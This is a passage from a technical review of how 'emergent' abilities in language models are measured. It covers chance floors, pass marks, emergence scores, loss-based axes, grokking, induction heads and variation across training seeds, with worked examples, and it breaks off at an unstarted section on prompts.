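The chance floor also makes early progress hard to detect on ordinary multiple-choice tests. If a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75k, or 26.5% when k is 2%. An analyst needs about 5,200 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that model from one that only guesses, at the usual 5% significance level. On a test with open answers and no lucky guesses, the same model has an 80% chance of getting at least one of 80 questions right.

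Several of the abilities that Wei and colleagues list as emergent come from tests of this kind. On MMLU, models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. On Word in Context, where guessing earns 50%, GPT-3 reached about 55% on the development questions, which alone could have looked like a small success, but only 49.4% on the test set.

A model can also score below the floor by not answering in the required form. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) 80 times reset the last layers of a small Qwen model and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most of the models scored near 0% because they failed to produce a valid option. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Only scores above 25% show knowledge, so a model that has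 merely learned to name an option can appear as a 25-point jump on a plot of raw accuracy.

### Gaps between models

Resolution is not an issue when the score is a probability read directly from the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* measures the probability of the correct token and still finds sharp rises from one model size to the next. But the study includes only five sizes of Pythia model, and a smooth curve can rise a lot between two of them.

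The GPT-3 family has the same problem in the size range where accuracy on three-digit addition rises most. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is 1.7 to 2.8 times the size of the one before. The next model is 13.5 times the size of the 13-billion one, and nearly all of the rise occurs between those two. If accuracy followed Hu and colleagues' formula between them, a model with 30 billion parameters would have scored about 32% and one with 70 billion about 60%. The plot would then show a steep climb over several models, but the published scores fit a sudden jump equally well.

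Schaeffer and colleagues list this sparse sampling of large models as the third source of apparent jumps. They also reproduced the effect with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. All-or-nothing scoring created a jump, which looked sharper when they tested few network sizes.

To fill the gaps, researchers usually have to combine models from different developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) did this with 77 models and four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. All four followed smooth S-shaped curves. The researchers fitted these curves to the weaker models, many of which scored only slightly above chance, and could often forecast where the stronger models' scores would start to rise sharply.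 They also registered forecasts for models that did not yet exist. Four months later, the forecasts held up well on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

This is strong evidence that sparse sampling made some published curves look more abrupt than they are. It does not quite show that the same abilities rise smoothly with size within a single model family, because the horizontal axis combined the models' scores on other benchmarks, and forecasts from training compute were much less accurate.

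### A number for sharpness

The emergence score is an attempt to measure abruptness without relying on the eye. BIG-Bench's developers introduced it as "breakthroughness", alongside a measure of steady improvement called linearity, as Berti and colleagues recount. For scores y₁, y₂ and so on, in order of model size, it is

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

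The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest. The numerator is the range of scores and the denominator is a typical step between models next to each other in size, so one big step among many small ones gives a high value.

Take five models that score 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The range is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58.
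2. The steps are 0.01, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.55, and their squares are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.3025.
3. The median of the squares is halfway between 0.0001 and 0.0009, which is 0.0005. Its square root is 0.0224.
4. The emergence score is 0.58 / 0.0224, or about 26.

If someone trains two more models, with sizes between the last two, and they score 0.20 and 0.40, the range is still 0.58. The squared steps are now 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.04, with a median of 0.0117 and a root of 0.108, so the emergence score drops to about 5. A straight line through seven models would score 6, because its range is six equal steps. By this measure the jump has gone, even though none of the original five models has changed.

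The score is just as sensitive to models at the other end of the curve. GPT-3's eight results for three-digit addition give an emergence score of 321. Leaving out the three smallest models, which add almost nothing to the rise, reduces it to 15. With all eight models, most of the steps lie on the flat part of the curve and the median step is only 0.25 points, but with five, half of the steps lie on the rise, which raises the median. For the same reason, filling the gap does not always lower the score much. Adding the hypothetical models with 30 and 70 billion parameters to the full set lowers it only from 321 to about 268.

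A test with too few questions can make the emergence score meaningless. On a 100-question test, the eight GPT-3 models might have got 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 8 and 80 sums right. Most of the differences between successive models are then zero, so the median difference is zero and the emergence score is infinite. If the first six scores had alternated between 0 and 1, the emergence score would have been 80.

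### Pass marks and judgement by eye

Wei and colleagues give no numerical threshold for "near-random" or "substantially above random". They say three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where the model got 8.4% of answers right. By that standard, two-digit addition had already appeared at 2.7 billion parameters, where the model got 8.9% right.

A fixed pass mark is more explicit but no less arbitrary. The next table shows the smallest GPT-3 model to reach each mark.

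| Pass mark | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 million | 13 billion |
| 5% | 2.7 billion | 13 billion |
| 10% | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| 50% | 13 billion | 175 billion |
| 90% | 175 billion | none |

The pass mark determines whether even the smallest model in the family counts as able to do two-digit addition or only the largest, which is 1,400 times its size.

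The choice of pass mark also changes the date when an ability appears. If the best models gain 2 points a month on some benchmark, raising the mark from 40% to 70% delays the ability's appearance by 15 months. The faster scores rise, the shorter the delay, so a date that hardly moves when the mark changes suggests a steep rise, provided there are enough models. With any mark from 9% to 80%, the 175-billion-parameter model is the first to pass three-digit addition, but this is partly because there was no model just below it in size.

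A cut-off does less harm when the scores fall into separate groups. Zhao and colleagues counted a training run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%. If most runs score well above or well below such a cut-off, moving it slightly reclassifies few of them.

Sorting curves by eye takes account of the whole shape, but another person may sort them differently, and many curves fit no obvious category. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* plots 74 BIG-Bench tasks, of which 12 are classed as steady and 6 as sudden, leaving 56 in neither group. The method's error rate is also unknown. Measuring it would require mixing curves of pure noise into the set and counting how many the annotators called emergent.

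### What the rules flag when nothing has changed

For numerical rules, the false-alarm rate is easy to calculate. Suppose five models of different sizes all guess on 100 four-option questions, so that each has a true score of 25%. If only the largest model passes, an ability will falsely appear to emerge at that size. The chance of this is less than one in a million with a pass mark of 50%, but 8% with a pass mark of 30%. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 30%, it is well below 0.1%. If models pass by scoring "above random", meaning statistically significant at the 5% level, the chance is about 4%. A longer test does not reduce it, because the significance threshold moves closer to 25% as the test grows.

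The emergence score is least reliable when success rates are close to zero. If five models all have a true success rate of 0.2% and take a 100-item test, the score comes out positive and infinite about one time in ten, usually because the largest model gets one item right by luck.

False alarms add up when researchers search a large benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that claims of emergence may suffer from this problem of multiple comparisons. They estimate that BIG-Bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. Even with 88,000 combinations, a rule with a 4% false-alarm rate would flag about 3,500 if every curve were noise.

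Statistical corrections reduce false alarms but also hide real changes. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' success on individual questions had changed after a round of training. The researchers made 4,848 comparisons, with 32 attempts at each question before training and 32 after. Without correction, a 5% threshold could have flagged as many as 242 comparisons by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results, and it flagged 32 comparisons. To be flagged at that level of strictness, a question that the model never solved before training would need at least 12 successes in 32 attempts afterwards. The researchers therefore warn that an unflagged comparison does not prove that nothing changed.

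A change-point test uses the whole series to estimate where, if anywhere, its level shifts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares this approach with separate tests at every step for finding where a model's chance of success jumps during its written reasoning. The researchers measured false alarms on flat series and counted a real jump as found only when a method identified its exact step. Uncorrected step-by-step tests flagged 3 to 10 times as many steps as the change-point method, and corrected ones missed more of the real jumps. The step-by-step tests found as many real jumps as the change-point method only at a false-alarm rate orders of magnitude higher.

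Analysts could also use change-point tests on capability curves, but five or eight models make a very short series. They would also have to choose the right alternative to a jump, because a test that compares a jump with a flat line will flag steady progress, such as scores of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. GPT-3's rise from 0.9% to 8.4% at three-digit addition is more than 11 standard errors, so the random choice of sums cannot explain it. Whether it counts as a jump still depends on the smooth curve the analyst expected.

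In *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the pass mark as a second axis next to the training checkpoint, so that an analyst can see which changes persist as the mark moves. Under their definition, a change becomes a candidate for emergence only after it has passed robustness tests, comparisons with null models and a separate check of the model's behaviour. So far they have worked this out only for a small constructed example, not for a real model.

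## What changes when the horizontal axis is loss or training time

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition curve upwards when model size is on a logarithmic axis. For each tenfold increase in size, accuracy rises by 26 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and by 64 points between 13 and 175 billion. On a linear axis the same line bends downwards, because accuracy rises by 1.2 points per billion parameters in the first range and only 0.44 in the second. Seven of the eight models then sit within the first 8% of the axis, and the ability seems to appear at the 13-billion-parameter model.

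The plot keeps its shape if the horizontal axis shows training compute instead of model size, because OpenAI trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which makes compute roughly proportional to size. If the axis shows release date, the points form a vertical line instead of a curve, because the eight models came out together.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

The vertical scale matters as much. Suppose a success rate starts at 0.1% and doubles with each new model, reaching 51.2% with the tenth. On a linear vertical axis, the first six models sit near zero, at 3.2% or less, and the last two doublings account for three-quarters of the rise, so a reader would probably conclude that the ability appeared with the eighth or ninth model. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the ten points form a straight line and no model stands out. The line cannot continue, because the next doubling would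 exceed 100%. A logarithmic axis also cannot show a score of zero, so the analyst must leave out models that never succeeded or plot an upper bound for them.

Rescaling an axis changes the distances between points but keeps their order. It can make a rise steeper or gentler, but it cannot close a true gap in a curve or remove a corner, where the slope changes abruptly. Switching to a different quantity can change the curve more, because it may also reorder the points.

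"Training time" can mean the number of updates to the model or the number of tokens processed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) plots the same training runs against both. Each run used a billion tokens, with 4 to 512 chunks of text per update. At 1,024 tokens per chunk, a billion tokens take about 244,000 updates with 4 chunks per update and 1,900 with 512. If those two runs gained an ability at the same update, the second would have processed 128 times as many tokens by then.

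### Scores plotted against loss

Neither size nor compute measures how much a model has learned. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA could outscore the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more text, with better filtering. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore put pre-training loss, the training loss in the first and longest phase of training, on the horizontal axis.

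The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve tasks, six in each language, ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to exams and maths problems. When they plotted scores against loss, all three models followed a single curve on every task, so models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same score. The models followed separate curves on most tasks when the researchers plotted scores against compute. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These landed largely on the same curves as the original three, so the pattern is not limited to checkpoints from the middle of a run.

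Scores on eight of the tasks improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. The 28 smaller models stayed close to that level on all four.

To check whether the scoring had caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Accuracy and the probability of the right option both stayed flat at the guessing level until the same loss, then rose. The Brier score was already improving before that, but it did not beat 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of a quarter, until the same point. Du and colleagues argue that, by the same standard, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer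 and colleagues had rescored.

The evidence from MMLU is good. The test has 14,042 questions, so a model that knew little more than 1% of the answers and guessed the rest would probably have scored detectably higher than one that guessed them all. The floor therefore did not come from having too few questions. The evidence from the maths problems is weaker because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match, on 1,319 questions in English and 1,212 in Chinese. Both the metric and the number of questions can keep early scores near zero.

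*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* used a different continuous measure, the probability of the right option's text, and found that it improves smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues object that this measure ignores the wrong options, which can also gain probability.

### A floor followed by a slope

Du and colleagues redefine an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With scores rescaled so that guessing earns zero, they write

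score(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold, and f increases as L falls. To relate this to model size, they use the scaling law L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, which holds for a fixed number of training tokens. N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability then appears at

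N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This would explain the thresholds in model size that Wei and colleagues reported, because a threshold in loss is also a threshold in size when the amount of training text is fixed.

The formula allows a jump at η because f need not start from zero, but the data do not show one. Du and colleagues describe performance on these tasks as climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the curve has a corner where the floor meets the slope, which is a much weaker finding than a sharp jump. How steep the climb looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Loss falls slowly late in a run, so a climb that covers a narrow range of loss may extend over most of the training tokens.

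The other half of the emergence claim is unpredictability. Du and colleagues say that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss, which is true when those scores are flat. But once one model has passed the threshold, researchers know it for every similar model trained on the same text, and the first model does not have to be large. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the entire run of the 1.5-billion model used about an eighteenth of the compute of the 32-billion run. A developer could find the threshold by training a small model for a long time, then calculate when a larger one would reach it. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not need a model past the threshold, because they used hints to forecast GSM8K scores from models still scoring near zero.

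A developer who relied on small models alone could not find a threshold below the lowest loss that anyone has reached. A small error in the estimated threshold also produces a large error in the estimated model size needed to reach it. If α is 0.1 and the threshold lies 0.50 above L∞, an analyst who places it 0.45 above L∞ will overestimate the required size almost threefold.

The figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the general pattern that models with the same loss have similar capabilities, even when their architectures differ, as long as the training data is fixed. It adds that the curves vary wildly between tasks and that some are not monotonic. Measuring loss per character instead of per token makes models with different tokenizers easier to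 compare. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between such a measure and benchmark scores, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Even a strong correlation can hide a bend. On Du and colleagues' four tasks with a flat start, the correlation between loss and score was still between −0.83 and −0.90.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. On this view, abilities arise from many simple components working together, and researchers should study how the network changes internally. They can do this most directly in small models, by measuring the components at successive checkpoints during training.

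### Grokking

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves on them quickly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, so that results wrap round like hours on a clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right, but did badly on the rest until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

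The researchers worked out the finished network's method from its weights. The network converts each number into angles at five frequencies, uses trigonometric identities to add the angles, and picks the answer that best matches the total. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs seriously hurt performance, while removing everything else improved the loss by 70%.

The researchers could then return to earlier checkpoints and use two losses to measure how far this mechanism had developed. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those five are removed, so it rises as the network starts to depend on them.

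| Measure | Epochs 1,400 to 9,400 | Epochs 9,400 to 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new sums | flat | falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

Loss is a continuous measure, but the loss on new sums still drops suddenly when accuracy jumps, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create this jump. The weights also change sharply at that point and become concentrated on a few frequencies, although the general method had formed well before then. Nanda and colleagues attribute the late jump to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights and here removes the memorised answers once they are no longer needed.

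Hidden progress is a useful warning only if someone can measure it before the jump. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies by studying the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically work this way, applying progress measures to earlier checkpoints in hindsight.

Researchers have had more success controlling grokking. The same review describes a theory in which a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete. The theory correctly predicted two new effects, in which a network loses its ability to generalise or gains only part of it. Researchers can also cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, more training data removed the delay between the drops in loss on training sums and new sums, but both drops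 were still sharp.

A jump in accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model has switched from memorising to understanding. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) found grokking even in linear models, where they could calculate its timing from factors such as the amount of data and the initial weights. They showed that the sharp rise in accuracy may be an artefact of the accuracy measure rather than a sign of such a switch.

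The time axis also affects how sudden grokking looks. Zhao notes that plots often use a logarithmic time axis because the delay can span orders of magnitude. The stretch from epoch 9,400 to 14,000 takes up 11.5% of a linear axis that ends at epoch 40,000, but less than 4% of a logarithmic axis that starts at epoch 1. Zhao defines the delay as the time test accuracy takes to reach a chosen level, divided by the time training accuracy takes to reach the same level, and points out that raising the level from 95% to 99% can change the result.

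### Induction heads

A logarithmic time axis makes changes early in a run look wider than a linear axis does. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found an early change in language models with up to 13 billion parameters, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In a run of 250 billion tokens, this stretch takes up 1% of a linear axis but about 9% of a logarithmic axis that starts at 100 million tokens.

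During the change, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The models were still learning, because their predictions of the 50th token kept improving, and a constant difference means that their predictions of the 500th improved too.

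Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next, which is the kind of copying whose arrival Howe forecast. A measure of how strongly each component attends to that following token also jumped. This measure and the gap in loss are both continuous, so neither a pass mark nor exact-match scoring caused the jump. The overall loss, which averages over many kinds of token, showed only a small bump.

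The shared timing could still be due to some third change in the network, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link by changing the models. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, and they did not show the jump. The researchers altered the architecture so that each position could also carry information about the previous token, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. In the simplest small models, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from earlier text.

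The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model but only about 15 of each large one, and they ran no removal tests on the large models. With so few snapshots, a gradual rise could look like a single step.

Results from simpler settings suggest that the jump is sharp and predictable. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of small transformers trained on an artificial task stayed flat, then fell suddenly to near zero just as induction heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that in a modified transformer the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length means about four times as much training. This rule does not carry over directly to natural text. In *Predicting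 the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, models that saw only 4, 8 or 16 tokens at a time formed no induction heads within a billion tokens of training, though under the rule they should have formed them soonest.

### A small transformer that learns to spell

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a jump on a linear time axis. They trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on a small Shakespeare collection for 600 epochs, with five seeds. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters of text.

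The loss on both training and validation text fell smoothly, but several statistics of the generated text changed abruptly around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words (those found in the Shakespeare collection) rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. Two measures of how regularly correct words occur, one based on their variance and the other on their whole distribution, each had a kink.

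Hong and Hong argue that so many continuous measures would not shift at the same time if the transition were an artefact of the metric. This argument is weaker than it looks, because all the measures come from the same generated text and involve two all-or-nothing steps. The first is counting only whole words as correct, which works like exact match and makes longer words appear late. The second is that, in the standard setting, the model always wrote the most probable character, so a tiny change in probabilities could change the text completely.

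The timing is also unclear. The paper places the transition at epochs 230 to 250 in its main results, but also describes epoch 300 as approaching the transition and epoch 350 as inside it. The number of different correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400, which is a quarter of the run.

Zhao sets a higher standard for calling a change a phase transition. A statistic other than the score, preferably one tied to the mechanism, should also change, and the change should sharpen as models, data or compute grow. Hong and Hong studied one small model on one text without looking inside the network, and they leave both checks to future work.

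## How averaging over questions, tasks and training runs hides or makes jumps

Nearly every point on a capability curve is an average over test questions, and many curves also average over tasks or training runs with different seeds. The average may rise smoothly even when every individual curve jumps, or stay flat and then climb even when the individual curves were changing all along.

### Many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

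A benchmark's total score can rise smoothly even if the score on every task jumps. Suppose a benchmark averages 50 tasks, and the score on each task jumps from 0 to 100% at its own threshold model size. The total score at any size is then the share of tasks with a threshold at or below that size. If the thresholds are spread evenly across two orders of magnitude, the total rises by 50 points per tenfold increase in size, in 2-point steps too small to notice. If 20 of the tasks had the same threshold, the total would jump by 40 points there.

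GPT-3's addition scores show a mild form of this with only two tasks. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the score on three-digit sums rises 72 points, but the average score on two-digit and three-digit sums rises only 58, because the 13-billion-parameter model had already made about half of the total gain on two-digit sums.

Training loss is an average over all tokens, which may be why it falls smoothly. According to the quantization model, a hypothesis about scaling laws, a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and the sum of these jumps looks smooth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* supports this view with a small transformer that had to compute 16 output bits, each from a different set of three input bits. The total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and the drops came when the model learned to compute individual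 bits. With thousands of skills instead of 16, the individual drops would be too small to see in the average.

In the same study, Pythia models also mastered different copying questions at different training steps, so the researchers followed one question per task. Krajewski and colleagues warn that a benchmark's curve depends on its mix of questions. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which results on some individual problems got worse with scale although the average improved smoothly.

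### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Pooling can also produce a flat line followed by a rise. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks that seem to show emergence, including MMLU. Their method has three steps:

1. Find by eye the amount of training compute at which accuracy begins to soar. For MMLU this is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.
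2. Rate each question's difficulty by how well the models below that threshold did on it. The metric is a version of the Brier score that looks only at the right option's share of the probability.
3. Sort the questions into up to ten equal groups by difficulty and plot each group separately.

Scores on the easiest questions typically rose, fell and then rose steadily. Scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the total score stayed flat. Above it, scores on both groups rose, and the total rose sharply.

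Larger models can do worse on a hard question when it contains a trap that only a fairly capable model falls into. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow. On average, the small models gave a probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't" and 0.18 to the correct option.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, built a test, NeQA, entirely from negated questions with two options. A model that overlooks the negation gives the answer to the original question, which is now wrong. Its score is roughly u·q + (1 − u)(1 − q), where q is its accuracy on the original questions and u is the share of negations it takes into account. If q rises evenly over five models, from 50% to 90%, while u goes from 0 to 2%, 10%, 80% and 100%, the scores are 50%, 40%, 34%, 68% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues found that q rose roughly in a straight line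 and that u followed an S-shaped curve. Splitting the task in this way explains why the total score can fall before it rises, but u itself still rises steeply.

Wu and Lo's sorting could create some of their pattern, because they sorted the questions using results from models that they then plotted. Suppose 20 small models guess at random on four-option questions that are all equally hard. They will be right about 43% of the time on the tenth of the questions where they did best, and 9% of the time on the tenth where they did worst. New models that also guess would score 25% on both groups, so scores on the "hard" questions would seem to rise. This effect may exaggerate the rise on hard questions above the threshold, but it cannot explain why scores on the easy ones rise there too. Wu and Lo also sorted the questions of three tasks that improve steadily and did not find the pattern, which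 makes it less likely that sorting explains all of it.

The result also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, scores on the easiest questions still followed the inverted U, but scores on the hardest ones fell to near zero and stayed there.

Wu and Lo used the separate trends to forecast the rise, using only data from models below the threshold. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and one to the hard ones, averaged the two and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU this predicted a steep climb, whereas an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. But they had located the threshold by looking at the finished curve, and had chosen the types of curve to suit the shapes they saw. With a slightly lower cut-off for the models used in the fit, their preferred version no longer predicted the climb on MMLU.

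### Training runs that succeed or fail

Suppose a model scores 90% on some task if its training run succeeds and 2% if the run fails. Runs succeed more often for larger models. Ten seeds at each of six model sizes might give the following results.

| Model size | Successful runs out of 10 | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 19.6% | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | 37.2% | 2% |
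| 4 | 6 | 54.8% | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 72.4% | 90% |
| 6 | 10 | 90.0% | 90% |

The mean score rises by 17.6 points at every step, but no model scores between 2% and 90%. An analyst who trained only one model per size, with these chances of success, would always see at least one jump of 88 points. In 61% of cases, the curve would have a single jump, at any size from the second to the sixth. In the other 39%, the ability would appear, vanish in a larger model and come back.

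Zhao and colleagues found this kind of split in real training runs. They trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 250 seeds per size for a counting task and 80 per set-up for a grammar task in which models turn statements into questions. For the larger of the two Qwen models in the MMLU experiments, the main text gives 80 seeds but an appendix gives 20.

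At many sizes, the addition models formed two clusters, one that could handle longer numbers and one that could not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, except that successful runs first appeared suddenly, once a model had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the components that gather information from earlier tokens.) Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task, which is below the size at which most runs succeed.

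In the grammar task, a model can learn either the correct rule of English or a simpler rule that fails on the test sentences. Models with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so again hardly any scored near the mean.

On the counting task, the mean score fell and then recovered as the models became wider, while the mean among runs that scored above 50% kept rising. Medium-width models succeeded less often than narrower ones but scored higher when they did succeed. A reader who saw only the overall mean would conclude that extra width had made the models worse at counting.

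### Two peaks under a continuous measure

Exact match could in principle have created the two clusters in the addition task, because a single wrong digit makes a 40-digit answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models with a continuous measure:

error = average over test sums of (the largest loss on any token in the answer)

They calculated the loss on each token given the correct tokens before it. They used the largest loss in the answer because a failing model may get only one or two digits wrong, which an average would hide. If 39 tokens have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 5, the average is only 0.13.

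The addition models still formed two peaks under this measure. On the counting task the split was less clear, with failing runs forming a wide bump on a long tail. For the smaller Qwen model, trained on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions, the distribution of MMLU loss also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the distribution of loss on the training text had only one.

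A continuous measure can still exaggerate a split. For example, raising per-token accuracy to the 40th power is a continuous operation, but it turns 0.90 and 0.99 into 1.5% and 67%. Loss has no upper limit, so it does not squeeze all failing runs into one end of the scale as exact match does. Two peaks in the distribution of loss across runs are therefore good evidence that the runs really fall into two groups.

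This is a problem for any emergence claim based on one run per model size. A steep rise may come from a real minimum size, a gradually rising chance of success, or both, and the curve looks the same in each case. The bound for zero successes on test questions also applies to seeds. One failed run is compatible with any success rate up to 95%, and ten failures out of ten with any rate up to 26%. Even recent forecasting work has few runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three seeds at each compute budget of their main model family except the largest, which had only one.

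To show how much luck matters, Zhao and colleagues picked out the most abrupt and the most linear of their 250 counting curves. Each curve used the same seed number at every model size, but the same seed gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. Each curve is therefore a series of independent draws, and some of the 250 will be extreme by chance. The histograms of all runs are stronger evidence than the two selected curves.

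It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. The addition, counting and grammar models were tiny, and the Qwen runs all started from the same trained model with its last layers reset. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model from scratch, because it would cost too much.

### Sparse attention patterns in the Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looked for the cause of random emergence in ordinary language models. It used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The four tasks were to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two named people a sentence must end with.

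A model counted as having an ability if its most probable next token was the right one at the end of training. On the copying task, all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. In the runs the researchers plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the all-or-nothing criterion had not created the jump.

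To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the checkpoint where the ability first appeared with the one just before it. They copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns, which determine how strongly each head draws on each earlier token, into the earlier checkpoint one head at a time. They then picked the 16 heads whose copied patterns raised the probability of the right answer most. Copying all 16 patterns together recovered most of the missing performance, although the rest of the network was unchanged. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

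The researchers chose the heads by their effect on a single question, so some might matter only for that question. To check, they compared the heads selected for different copying questions in the 410-million-parameter models. For each pair of questions, an average of 23% of the heads selected for either question were selected for both, compared with 5% for heads picked at random. This overlap suggests that the models use partly the same mechanism for different copying questions.

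Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why these patterns take so long to form. In one task, the model had to find a few relevant cells in a long row, and adding cells prolonged the initial plateau in the loss. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, it learned almost at once. Models with more attention heads learned faster, probably because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often. The Pythia evidence covers only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

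Benchmark scores are much more stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of the same five sizes. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with sudden spikes in training loss. But on four of the eight benchmarks, every model scored at chance, which left little room for seeds to differ.

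Stable averages can hide differences between training runs on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much models from two runs agreed in the options they chose, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found a score of about 0.5. On four-option questions, if the models use all options equally often, they choose the same one only about 62% of the time. A model from one run may therefore learn something that a model from another does not, even though their benchmark scores are nearly the same.

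### How the prompt changes the curve

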